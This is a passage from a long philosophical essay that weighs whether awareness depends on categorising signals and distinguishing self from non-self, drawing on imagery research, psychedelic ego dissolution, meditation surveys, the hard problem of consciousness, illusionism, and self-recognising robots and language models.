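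One reply is Lau's three-way classification, in which the monitor can class activity as imagery instead of noise, and the person then experiences it *as* imagery. The worked example would then need a second threshold, perhaps at 0.5. A total below 0.5 would count as noise and stay unconscious, a total between 0.5 and 2.5 would produce imagery, and a total above 2.5 would seem real. The imagery experiments provide evidence for the upper threshold but didn't test for the lower one.

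In dreams, the brain produces the whole scene, and the dreamer usually believes it is real. Defenders can treat this as a mistake by the monitor. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Dijkstra is testing the idea that the brain infers reality when sensory signals are strong and the person isn't deliberately controlling them. Dreamers rarely control their dreams, so a dream would lack one of the main signs of imagination. This is a plausible explanation of why dreams seem real, but the stripe experiments involved only people who were awake.

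Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming, yet the dream still looks real. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) uses this to separate two kinds of reality monitoring. One affects how real an experience seems, and the other is what the person believes about it. A lucid dreamer gets only the second right. The distinction lets defenders of the categorisation account explain why knowing that something is imaginary doesn't make it look imaginary.

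These answers save the theory but reduce the self's role in it. Perception comes from the world, while imagery and dreams come from the person's own brain, and all three are conscious. In Lau's account, only noise stays unconscious. Imagery and noise both come from the brain, yet Lau has to class imagery as conscious, along with perception. This counts against a defender who might call the separation of signals from noise a kind of self/non-self distinction because noise comes from the brain. If Lau is right, telling self from non-self affects whether an experience seems real, while telling signal from noise determines whether there is an experience at all.

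## Can there be awareness without a sense of self?

Awareness may require the ability to tell self from non-self, even if that ability isn't enough to produce it. Some people say they have been aware without any sense of being anyone, usually after taking a psychedelic drug or meditating for many years. If they are right, awareness doesn't need a sense of self. Philosophers disagree about what these people lost, partly because they disagree about the least that counts as a self.

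### How small can a self be?

A woman with a headache doesn't have to work out whose head hurts, but she learns about her husband's headaches from what he says and how he looks. Zahavi argued that nobody becomes aware of a toothache by recognising it as their own, and he thinks every experience appears to its subject in this direct way. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, call this "for-me-ness" and regard it as a minimal self. It isn't an extra sensation, and it doesn't require language or reflection. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, quote a similar definition from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, for whom the minimal self is the subject of an experience at a single moment, without a past or a future.

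Metzinger thinks the self is something the brain may or may not represent. In his theory, the brain builds a model of its own body and mental states. Northoff (2013) explains in *Brain and self* that people assume there must be an inner entity behind this model because nobody can observe the processes that produce it. Metzinger concludes that there are self-models but no selves. A self-model is part of what a person experiences, like the sight of a chair, so it could disappear while other experiences continue.

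With the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke, Metzinger also described the simplest experience of being a self, which they call "minimal phenomenal selfhood". Woźniak quotes their definition, which includes having a body, being somewhere in space and time, and being able to control oneself and one's attention. This self is much richer than Zahavi's, although both sides call theirs minimal. A person who lost track of her body and location would no longer have the self that Blanke and Metzinger describe, but she could still have for-me-ness.

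### Moving the boundary

In the rubber-hand illusion, people feel that a rubber hand is theirs, and they also report that their real hand no longer seems to belong to them. Some researchers have found that the real hand gets colder, though others dispute this. In full-body versions, participants wear a headset that shows a body in front of them, and they see it touched while they feel the same touches. Millière and colleagues describe participants who felt closer to a virtual body, or outside their own.

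These illusions show that people can be wrong about which body is theirs, and where they are, without becoming any less aware. But the illusions move the boundary between self and other without removing it, since someone who feels she is across the room from her own body still feels that she is somewhere.

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own thoughts and feelings, and some say the world looks flat. *Consciousness in active inference* explains this as the brain wrongly concluding that nothing it does will make much difference. The person then stops seeing things as opportunities to act, which would explain the flatness.

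Thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, is a harder case because the person experiences a thought as someone else's. One explanation is that the brain fails to predict the thought and so attributes it to an outside cause, as it might with a touch that comes later than expected.

Some philosophers have used both conditions to argue that experience doesn't require a self. But a patient who complains of an inserted thought still places it in her own mind. She has lost the sense of producing the thought, or of owning it, yet it appears to her and not to the doctor. Her case is therefore good evidence that people can experience a thought without a sense of owning it, but it is weak evidence against for-me-ness.

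### What people lose on psychedelics

Researchers call the loss of self under psychedelics "ego dissolution". *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a clinical review of evidence from 2025 and 2026, links it to doses of at least 20 mg of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. The most extreme reports involve 5-MeO-DMT, a drug found in a toad's toxin.

A common measure is the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, on which people rate eight statements from 0 to 100. One is "I lost all sense of ego". Day and Zahavi complain that none of the statements explains what "ego" or "self" means. A person who had stopped worrying about his career and a person who couldn't find his body might both answer 90. Another scale, the 5D-ASC, separates a feeling of boundlessness from an anxious loss of self, according to *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*. This helps distinguish pleasant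 experiences from frightening ones, but it doesn't establish what the person lost.

Losing the sense of self can mean three different kinds of loss. Some people lose their personal story. One user of psychedelics, for example, reported forgetting that he was male, human and on Earth. Others lose the boundary of the body and feel that they are merging with their surroundings or have no body at all. The third and most disputed kind is the loss of any reference to oneself.

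People on 5-MeO-DMT often seem to lose track of where they are. In an online survey of 515 users that Millière and colleagues describe, 88 per cent reported some loss of awareness of their location, and 97 per cent reported some loss of their usual sense of time. Completely losing the sense of self seems to be rarer. In a clinical study that Day and Zahavi cite, people who took high doses generally kept a sense of self, and only a few reported that it had dissolved completely.

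Brain scans may help explain the loss of the personal story. People who report more ego dissolution on LSD tend to have a weaker connection between the parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortex. Millière and colleagues suggest that the retrosplenial cortex helps pass memories from the hippocampus to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves. Damage to the retrosplenial cortex can make people forget their past, so a weakened connection might temporarily make someone forget that they are human.

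Other findings may relate to the body. *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Ego Dissolution* summarises earlier work on LSD that links ego dissolution to changes in how the angular gyrus and the insula communicate with the rest of the brain. The angular gyrus is near the temporoparietal junction, which helps locate the self in space, and the insula helps people sense the inside of their bodies.

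Similar experiences can have different causes, however. *The modular mind and psychiatry* compares ego dissolution with psychiatric disorders of the self. The experiences are alike, but the disorders involve rigid and excessive connections between brain networks, while psychedelics make communication across the brain more flexible. The drug studies also compare brain activity with answers to vague questionnaires, so they can't show whether anyone lost every form of self.

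### Did anyone lose everything?

When the writer Michael Pollan took 5-MeO-DMT, he felt as if his "I" had been blown to confetti, but he was still conscious and terrified. The philosopher Chris Letheby argues that experiences like this lack even the for-me-ness that most ordinary experiences have. The philosopher Raphaël Millière distinguished six forms of self-consciousness, including thinking about oneself, feeling that one's body is one's own and feeling in control of one's thoughts. He argued in 2020 that 5-MeO-DMT can remove all six.

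Letheby had quoted four reports of drug experiences, and Millière had quoted 23. Day and Zahavi analysed 411 reports of 5-MeO-DMT use, nearly all from Erowid, a website where people describe their drug experiences anonymously. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 reports. The table lists the changes they identified, and a report could count towards more than one row.

| Change | Example | Share of reports |
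|---|---|---|
| Losing one's identity or thoughts about oneself | No sense of being human | 5.6% |
| Losing ownership or control of one's thoughts | Racing thoughts that didn't seem one's own | 2.2% |
| Losing track of where or when one is | Being outside time | 15.6% |
| Losing ownership or control of one's body | Being made entirely of thought | 9.5% |
| A stronger or expanded self | Swimming in an ocean of oneself | 12.9% |
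| Losing nearly everything, or everything | Feeling that there was "nothing to me" | 16.8% |

Day and Zahavi agree that the drug can remove all six of Millière's forms but think for-me-ness remains. They call this state "radically minimal self-consciousness". The person is still a subject but does not know who that subject is, as if she had woken with complete amnesia, unable to move, in a dark room. This would explain why some people avoid the word "I" when they describe the experience, or put a question mark after it.

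Their best argument is about what people mean by the words they use. Elsewhere in his account, Pollan describes the ego as an "inner neurotic" that keeps people working, competing and seeking approval. He could lose that ego and still be the one feeling his terror. He also says that words fail him, which Letheby and Millière left out.

Their argument from emotion is weaker. They find it hard to see how anyone could be terrified unless the experience mattered to *someone*. It did matter to Pollan, whose body and brain were producing the terror. But Day and Zahavi had set aside the question of whether an experience has an owner to ask whether the owner *feels* like one, and Pollan's terror shows only that the experience had an owner.

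The reports can't show which of the two interpretations is correct. Day and Zahavi couldn't ask the writers what they meant, and about a quarter of the reports involved other drugs as well. Day sorted the descriptions, and Zahavi, who has defended the minimal self for decades, checked the sorting. They first put possible cases of total loss of self in their own category, then interpreted them as radically minimal self-consciousness. Letheby could accept the same 69 reports and call the experiences selfless.

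Day and Zahavi don't think any report could settle the matter in Letheby's favour. They hold that a conscious state is by definition one that appears to its subject, so looking for exceptions is misguided. Millière now accepts that every conscious state has this "for-me-ness" but prefers not to call it self-consciousness, so his remaining disagreement with them is mostly about terminology. Day and Zahavi's position is consistent, but if for-me-ness is just what it is for a state to be conscious, a theory of the origin of awareness has to explain for-me-ness and can't use it as the explanation.

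### Meditators and "pure awareness"

In his later work, Metzinger looks for the simplest possible experience instead of the simplest self. He hypothesises that people can be aware of awareness itself, without any sense of time, place, agency or personal history, and without a first-person perspective. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online in five languages to find out what this is like.

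Gamma and Metzinger asked participants to choose one experience of "pure awareness" and answer 92 questions about it, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100. They received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. They then grouped questions that people tended to answer in similar ways, settling on 12 groups. One group combined emptiness, the dissolving of boundaries and a "pure knowing" that seemed to have nothing to do with the person. People who rated these highly also tended to report less of a sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger take this as evidence of an awareness that knows itself without involving an ego.

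The survey shows that many meditators describe their experiences this way, but it is weaker evidence that the self was absent. Metzinger drew the questions from contemplative literature and the advice of advanced practitioners, so people familiar with those traditions may have recognised the expected description. He also recruited participants by emailing committed meditators and asking them to pass the survey on. About half the participants gave answers more than ten points apart to two almost identical questions about "radiance". The 12 groups accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

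Day and Zahavi could also accept the result. An awareness that knows itself is close to what they mean by for-me-ness, and they would ask why it doesn't count as a minimal self.

More detailed interviews suggest that some sense of the body may remain. Millière and colleagues describe a meditator with about 20,000 hours of practice who could bring on a state without any sense of "me" or "mine". He had no sense of location and couldn't tell his right hand from his left, but he still had a faint background sense of having a body.

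Such states also bear on whether awareness requires categorising. Josipovic (2021), in *Implicit–explicit gradient of nondual awareness or consciousness as such*, argues that awareness can continue without labelling things or dividing experience into a subject and its objects. If so, awareness doesn't require categories that the person experiences. Josipovic grants that processes the person can't access may still use concepts. The categorising that Barrett and Miller describe doesn't need labels, so a meditator's brain may still sort sounds after the meditator has stopped naming them.

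### A self-model that reports no control

In *Consciousness in active inference*, the philosopher George Deane identifies awareness with the brain's estimate of how well its actions are working, and he offers an explanation of cases in which the ordinary self disappears. Like Friston and Seth, he treats the self as something the brain infers. He calls the brain's model of the self "deep" because it covers everything from the next movement of a hand to plans for the coming months.

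He adopts a proposal by Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston that psychedelics reduce the precision of the brain's high-level expectations. Prediction errors that the brain would usually explain away at a lower level then spread upwards. The results of a person's own movements and thoughts become hard to predict, as if every touch of her own hand arrived late. Her brain stops treating itself as the cause of these results, and she experiences this as the loss of her self.

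According to Deane, the brain is still estimating its control but has reached an unusual result, just as a fuel gauge that points to empty is still working. This estimate would also explain why these experiences are so emotional. Unmet goals stop causing distress because the brain gives them less weight, while sights and sounds seem unusually informative and therefore significant. Deane follows Carhart-Harris and Friston in linking complete ego dissolution with bliss and incomplete dissolution with fear.

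Pollan's report doesn't fit this easily, since his terror continued after his "I" had gone. Deane could say that Pollan's ego hadn't completely dissolved. But he would need a reason other than the terror, because otherwise no report could count against the link between fear and incomplete dissolution.

It is also unclear what would count against the larger theory. If feeling in control, feeling powerless and feeling like nobody all result from the same estimate, reports of losing the sense of self can't show that the estimate has stopped. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the estimate in the brain and find out whether awareness ever continues without it.

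Deane concedes that the dispute may depend on definitions. If self-consciousness means being conscious of oneself *as* oneself, he accepts that ego dissolution may remove it completely, and says his theory then doesn't make awareness depend on self-consciousness. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves his theory with a "self" that the person needn't feel or recognise.

His explanation also counts against other versions of the thesis. If he is right, the drug disrupts the process that separates self-caused events from outside ones, yet people remain intensely aware. Awareness would then require the brain to keep evaluating how things are going, but not to correctly identify which events it caused.

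### What might continue without being felt

People describe ego dissolution only after it has ended, when their usual self is back and their memory of the experience may be poor. One person remembered it only "as a pale fact, not a reality". Someone who remembers having no sense of self may really have lost it, or may have had one and forgotten it. Poor memory could also make people exaggerate how aware they were. But memory errors are unlikely to explain all the cases, because so many people describe staying aware while losing their sense of identity, body or location.

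A theory that says awareness requires people to *feel* like a particular person, or like a body in a particular place, is therefore probably wrong. This isn't a problem for Metzinger, who never thought such a feeling was necessary, or for Zahavi's version, because for-me-ness is such a minimal requirement. But it is a problem for Damasio if his core self has to include a felt owner, since he holds that all human consciousness comes with a sense of self.

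Losing the sense of self is less of a problem for theories that require only an unfelt process. Edelman's theory, for example, doesn't require a person to feel her body, and her brain continues to regulate her breathing and heartbeat when she stops feeling it. The corrections for eye movements in Merker's theory are normally unconscious too, so losing the sense of self is no reason to think they have stopped.

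Researchers could compare how a person's brain responds to her own touch and to somebody else's during ego dissolution, as they could with infants. She would have to move her own hand, which may be impossible at the height of a 5-MeO-DMT experience, but an experienced meditator might manage it. If her brain stopped distinguishing the touches while she remained aware, awareness wouldn't depend on that distinction. If it continued to distinguish them, the result would be consistent with the theory, but would support it only weakly unless the distinction also disappeared when people lost consciousness. The brain also regulates heartbeat and breathing during ego dissolution, for example, but this does little to explain awareness because it continues in dreamless sleep.

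## Does explaining what awareness does explain why it is felt?

Suppose researchers found a brain process that occurs whenever people are aware, even during ego dissolution, and stops in dreamless sleep. If it turned out to be a special way of categorising signals and marking some as the brain's own, many philosophers would still ask why that process feels like anything.

### The argument in five steps

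In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. His list of easy problems begins with how a system discriminates, categorises and reacts to things around it, and also includes how it accesses its own internal states. He expects these problems to take a century or two, and calls them easy only because finding a mechanism that performs each function would clearly solve them.

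Genes are a good comparison. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so once biologists had shown how DNA does this, nobody could sensibly ask why DNA was *also* a gene. Feeling a touch doesn't seem to be a job in this sense. Applied to categorising and the self, the argument goes like this:

1. To explain how a brain sorts its input and marks some of it as its own is to describe a mechanism that does these things.
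2. Whatever the mechanism is, one can suppose without contradiction that it works and nobody feels anything.
3. So no description of the mechanism entails that anybody feels anything.
4. An explanation of why there is feeling would have to entail that there is.
5. So the mechanism doesn't explain why sorting and self-marking come with feeling.

In the case of the woman in the dark, describing every neuron involved would only explain more fully how her brain came to treat the hand on her arm as her own.

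A common reply compares awareness to life, which vitalists thought no physical process could explain until biochemistry proved them wrong. Chalmers answers that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could do what organisms do, such as reproduce and adapt, whereas he accepts that mechanisms can do everything brains do. This shows that the two cases differ, but not that the gap is permanent. Block, who also thinks there is a gap, allows that people may one day have concepts that close it.

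Chalmers thinks theories of consciousness can still achieve a good deal. Some explain the structure of experience, as Bennett does with the difference between hunger and thirst. Others identify the process that accompanies experience, and Chalmers puts part of Edelman's work in this group. He is more critical of theories that describe a mechanism and then introduce experience in a step that looks "something like magic", and gives Humphrey's as an example.

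He proposes treating experience as fundamental, as physicists treat electric charge, and looking for laws that connect it with physical processes. The claim about categorising and the self could be one of these laws. It would then predict which creatures are aware, but its supporters would have given up on explaining feeling in terms of what the brain does.

### Zombies and super-blindsight

Step 2 concerns what people can suppose, while the zombie argument draws a conclusion about what is possible. Zombies are exact physical duplicates of people, but without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the simplest version of the argument: zombies are conceivable, whatever is conceivable is possible, so zombies are possible. If so, the physical facts don't determine whether anyone is aware. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked whether God, after making the whole physical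 universe, still had work to do to make its creatures feel.

The zombie argument depends heavily on what "conceivable" means. Someone who knows little mathematics can loosely conceive that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, even though this is impossible. The argument therefore needs a stricter sense, in which something is conceivable only if reasoning alone can't rule it out. It is less obvious that zombies are conceivable in that sense. A zombie would sniff roasting coffee, say that it loved the smell and perhaps write a book about the hard problem. Dennett thinks that people who find zombies conceivable haven't fully imagined all this.

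Defenders answer with another thought experiment, in which tiny people take over the work of someone's neurons and pass on the signals by phone. Whether the resulting system would feel anything seems to be an open question, and it is hard to see why replacing the tiny people with neurons would settle it.

This makes it plausible that nobody can yet rule zombies out, but it is weaker evidence that zombies are possible, partly because the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Keith Frankish and others point out that one can also conceive of "anti-zombies", physical duplicates of people whose physical make-up alone makes them conscious. Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because a zombie would have the same physical make-up as an anti-zombie and so would have to be conscious. Chalmers replies that anti-zombies aren't really conceivable, but his opponents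 can say the same of zombies.

The hard problem arises even if zombies are impossible. Block asks why brains like ours couldn't exist without experience, and adds that he isn't claiming they could: "I just want to know why not." A theory of awareness should be able to answer that question.

Block also describes a less extreme case. Real blindsight patients guess only when someone asks them to. A "super-blindsight" patient would learn to prompt himself to guess, and the knowledge that an X was in his blind field would pop into his head. He could reason from it and say, "I know there's an X there, but I don't see it." He would categorise the shape correctly, know that the blind field was his, and use the information freely, without any visual experience of the X.

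No such patient is known. A functionalist, who holds that mental states are defined by what they do, can also reply that this man has much poorer access to the X than a sighted person. If he could describe the typeface and colour of every word on a page, it would be hard to believe that he saw nothing. The case therefore shows that *some* access and self-reference could occur without experience, but it does not show that access as rich as ordinary sight could occur without it.

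Block also criticises a theory in which an event becomes conscious when the brain connects its record of the event with its representation of oneself. He objects that animals and babies may have no such representation, yet can presumably feel pain. He adds that seeing red and seeing green seem equally "mine" but feel different, so belonging to the self can't be all there is to an experience. A theorist who combines the self with categorising can answer the second objection by using categories to explain the difference between red and green. The first is harder to answer, unless the representation of the self is simple enough for a baby to have.

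### Harnad's robot

Harnad thinks cognition consists in categorising. One of his examples is sorting newborn chicks by sex, which takes years of practice with experts correcting mistakes. He thinks learning algorithms, including artificial neural networks, might explain how people acquire such skills, but he denies that explaining these skills would also explain feeling.

Harnad's essay *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) describes a hypothetical robot that can do everything a person can, for a lifetime. A more elaborate version also reproduces what happens inside the brain. Anyone who understood the robot's mechanism could explain everything it did. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad adds that even if an omniscient deity confirmed that the robot felt, the hard problem would be no easier, because people still wouldn't know how or why it felt.

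Pain seems to serve a purpose by making people protect an injury, but Harnad asks what the feeling adds. A mechanism could detect the damage, pull the hand out of the fire, remember the fire and warn others about it without feeling anything. A post on his blog, *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, extends the question to reward and punishment. Getting sick is enough to teach an animal to avoid poisonous food, so why does the sickness also feel bad? This question is a problem for Bennett, and for Ginsburg and Jablonka, because their theories rely on learning from good and bad outcomes.

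Harnad concludes in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) that a complete causal explanation of cognition leaves feeling with nothing to cause, and that the problem may be insoluble. This conclusion is less secure than his point about the robot, because it treats feeling as an additional cause competing with the mechanism. Feeling could instead be part of how the mechanism works. Block compares it to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without water, but water is still part of what makes the hydraulic one work. Pain might likewise be the way animals do something that a robot does differently. That would give pain a function, though it wouldn't explain why the process that performs this function in animals feels like anything.

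### What if pain just is a brain process?

The best functionalist reply is to reject the demand for a further explanation. Philosophers' stock example is the claim that pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Most people who hear this want to know why the firing hurts. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, thinks they are making a mistake. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, and it makes sense to ask why he had two names, or how anyone knows they were the same man, but not why Twain *was* Clemens. Likewise, if pain is C-fibre firing, there aren't two things whose connection needs explaining.

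This reply rejects step 4. Papineau points out that nobody could deduce from the physical facts alone that today is Tuesday, yet nobody finds this mysterious. He thinks awareness seems different because people still picture pain as something the fibres *give off*, even when they say the two are identical. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend step 4 and hold that a reductive explanation of experience fails unless the experience can be deduced from the physical facts alone.

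Papineau also argues directly that pain is physical. Pain makes people pull their hands away, and physical causes are enough to explain physical movements, so pain couldn't have this effect unless it were itself physical. Edelman couldn't have used this argument, because in his later account experience causes nothing.

Defenders of this reply concede that nobody can work out from a description of the brain what pain feels like, or that it feels like anything. Chalmers thinks this concession is enough to make his case, because an identity that can't be derived from physics has to be accepted as basic, much like one of his laws. Papineau would say that identities, unlike laws, leave nothing to explain. If the identity is true, Papineau has the stronger argument.

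But supporters still need evidence to show which process awareness is identical with. The experiments on hidden numbers make it unlikely that awareness is simply categorising, though it might still be identical with some more specific kind of sorting and self-marking. A rival theorist can give the same reply about a different process, so the reply defends functional theories in general without favouring this one.

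### What if the feeling is an illusion?

Dennett and Frankish defend illusionism, the more radical view that experiences seem to have private qualities that no description can capture, but nothing has such qualities. On this view, the brain misrepresents its own states as having them. Dennett thinks consciousness is a large collection of abilities to handle information, so taking it away while leaving all the abilities in place makes no sense.

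Illusionists concede more to Chalmers than other functionalists do. They can agree that no mechanism would ever explain the qualities he has in mind, and conclude that those qualities do not exist. They can instead use categorisation and the self-other distinction to explain why the brain classifies some of its states as felt and as its own. Graziano's model of attention is one account of how the brain might do this.

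The obvious objection is that someone who seems to be in agony is surely in agony, whereas a traveller who seems to see water may be seeing a mirage. Chalmers argues that experience is what the theory was supposed to explain, so scientists can't drop it as they dropped the vital spirit, which was only posited to explain other things. Illusionists reply that seeming to be in agony consists in judging that something is terribly wrong, wanting it to stop, being unable to think about anything else, and so on.

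Illusionism is consistent, though very hard to believe. Illusionists expect this, because a powerful illusion would be hard to stop believing. But people would find illusionism just as hard to believe if it were false, so their disbelief is no evidence either way. Illusionists still have to explain what produces the illusion and why pain matters so much if it has no felt quality. They also have to account for newborns, who presumably have no opinions about their experiences, so the misrepresentation would have to be much simpler than a belief.

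### Why do people say there is a problem?

In 2018 Chalmers proposed the meta-problem, which is the question of why people *say* that consciousness is hard to explain. Both sides can work on it, because talking and writing are behaviour, and even someone who thinks mechanisms can't explain feeling should expect a mechanism to explain the talk. Byrnes's model of awareness as a container is one attempt to describe such a mechanism, and Graziano's robot, which insists that it has a non-physical "mental possession" of an apple, is another.

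Harnad raised a similar question in a blog post, *Why Would Turing-Indistinguishable Zombies Talk About Feelings*. He suggests that if humans could do everything they do without feeling anything, there would be no explanatory gap, and neuroscientists would only have to explain human abilities. But these unfeeling humans would still write essays about the explanatory gap, and neuroscientists would have to explain why.

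Chalmers concedes that it may be possible to explain people's conviction that they are conscious without mentioning consciousness. This is a problem for him, because a zombie would be equally convinced, and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, whereas zombies have none. The philosopher Robert Kirk objects that getting to know an experience involves attending to it, remembering it and comparing it with others. All of these are causal processes, so an experience that caused nothing couldn't take part in them. This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks experience has no effects, but not to Papineau, who thinks it has them.

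Illusionists must show that once we have explained why people are convinced that awareness is felt, there is nothing left to explain. Identifying a mechanism that produces this conviction is not enough to show that.

Categorisation and the self-other distinction don't seem to fully answer the meta-problem. A fly uses both when it allows for the effect of its own turning on what it sees, but it presumably doesn't find its vision impossible to describe. A full answer would need something more, such as a model of the brain's own states, which could have evolved long after feeling did.

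### Could a different function explain awareness?

Even if some function explains awareness, it may not be categorisation with a self-other distinction. Global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory are prominent alternatives, and neither requires a self.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | What this means for sorting and the self |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Many parts of the brain share its content | Separate processors can sort things and detect the body's own movements unconsciously. A content becomes conscious when it is shared, whether or not it concerns the self |
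| Integrated information | It belongs to a system whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that the whole is more than the sum of its parts | A network whose signals run only one way could sort perfectly and feel nothing |

According to the workspace theory, one part of the brain sorted the hidden numbers, but the result never spread widely enough to reach awareness. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who introduced the original version of the theory, compared the workspace to a blackboard that all the brain's specialised processors can read. Chalmers thinks this explains access, but asks why making information widely available in the brain should feel like anything.

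Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, starts from what he takes to be the essential features of experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. His theory isn't functional in the usual sense, because it allows two systems to sort the same inputs in the same way, one consciously and the other not. It avoids the objection that function never entails feeling, but only if Tononi is right to identify experience with integrated information, and that claim needs its own defence.

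In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the two theories in *Nature*. Supporters of each theory had helped settle the predictions in advance. The researchers used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for as long as the picture was there. The burst at the picture's disappearance and the lasting synchrony were both mostly missing, although some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

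These results count against specific claims about where and when conscious activity occurs. They don't support the theory that awareness comes from categorising and the self, because a rival theory's failed prediction isn't evidence for it. The researchers could tell from brain activity which category of picture a person was looking at, but the pictures were all easy to see, so the experiment can't show whether categorising them made people aware of them. The experiment also didn't vary whether anything belonged to the self. Even if all of one theory's predictions had been correct, that wouldn't have answered Chalmers's question.

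### Machines that recognise themselves

Image classifiers sort photographs into thousands of categories, and robots can learn to tell their own bodies from other things. If these machines feel nothing, categorisation and the self-other distinction can't be sufficient for awareness.

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) describe one of the clearer cases, a humanoid robot called TIAGo that moves its arm in front of a mirror, another robot or a person. A neural network learns where the hand should appear for each joint position. Like Kahl and Kopp's handwriting program, the robot then uses its prediction errors to work out whether it is watching its own movements. It doesn't use appearance, so it wouldn't mistake an identical robot for itself if that robot moved differently.

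Lanillos and colleagues call the processes they modelled unconscious, and don't claim that TIAGo is aware. They suggest that a machine could pass part of the mirror test without being self-conscious.

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that some language models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models with better-than-chance accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a self/non-self distinction than TIAGo's performance, because a model might succeed just by matching a familiar style. Models' output about having feelings is also poor evidence that they have them, because models are trained on human writing and developers can train them to produce either claims or denials of feeling.

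The refutation works only if we know that these machines lack awareness. Someone convinced that sorting and self-marking are enough for awareness can accept everything in the paper about TIAGo and conclude that the robot is slightly aware. If Chalmers is right that no description of a mechanism entails feeling, it is hard to see how a description could entail the absence of feeling. A critic who relies on his argument therefore can't also use TIAGo's wiring to prove that the robot feels nothing.

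TIAGo can still count against the theory without refuting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic is 95 per cent sure that TIAGo feels nothing, and 90 per cent sure that it has both capacities in the sense the theory intends. If the theory is true, then either TIAGo is aware or it lacks one of the capacities. So the critic's confidence in the theory can't consistently be higher than:

P(TIAGo is aware) + P(TIAGo lacks a capacity) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

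The result depends entirely on those starting figures, and experts disagree widely about them. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines evidence about a system with the user's confidence in different theories. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and isn't an empirical estimate.

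Another approach is to ask whether a machine would *need* awareness. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that animals need it because the circuits that perception and imagery share can also set off automatic reactions. If an early mammal planning a route along a branch imagines a predator at the far end, the image could trigger a fight-or-flight reaction. To plan safely, the animal has to distinguish what is happening from what it is only imagining. Engineers can build a machine without these automatic reactions, so such a machine could reason just as well without making this distinction.

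This is a plausible reason for animals to monitor what is real, as Dijkstra and Fleming's participants did when they imagined stripes. It doesn't show that the monitoring is felt. Sritriratanarak and Garcia take no position on whether it is, and describe the animal's knowledge of what is real as "subconscious, computational". Their argument suggests that intelligence alone is a bad guide to awareness in machines.

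### Does awareness require life?

Anil Seth has a principled reason for denying that TIAGo is aware. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, cite his work of 2025 and 2026 as a challenge to computational functionalism, which holds that the right computations are enough for consciousness on any hardware. Seth argues that while software can be neatly separated from the computer it runs on, what a brain does can't be neatly separated from what it is made of. He thinks a simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything.

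Functionalists can answer with a thought experiment from Chalmers. Surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person goes on talking and behaving as before. If the experience faded along the way, the person would sincerely describe bright colours while seeing almost none, and would have no way of noticing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks any system with the same detailed organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. He accepts that the right organisation always comes with feeling, but denies that function explains it. Someone can therefore take the hard problem seriously and still expect some machines to be aware.

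Seth can question whether the chips are possible. A neuron's signals depend on its chemistry and energy supply, and a chip that reproduced all of this might have to be very like a living cell. This is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that being alive is what matters. Biological naturalism also faces the hard problem, because neither a complete description of metabolism nor a description of a computation entails feeling.

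Chandaria and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to the level at which people describe a system. They distinguish five levels, including its behaviour, its computations and its organisation as an organism. The meaning of "self" also depends on the level. TIAGo distinguishes itself from others in its behaviour and its computations, but nothing happens to it if it gets the answer wrong. By "self", Edelman and Seth mean a body that must regulate itself to survive. TIAGo has no such body, so it isn't a counterexample to their versions.

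They would still need evidence that awareness depends on this kind of self. The creatures that people agree are aware are all alive, and all have brains that sort things, make predictions and register the creature's own movements. As long as these features always occur together, observing such creatures can't show which of them awareness depends on.
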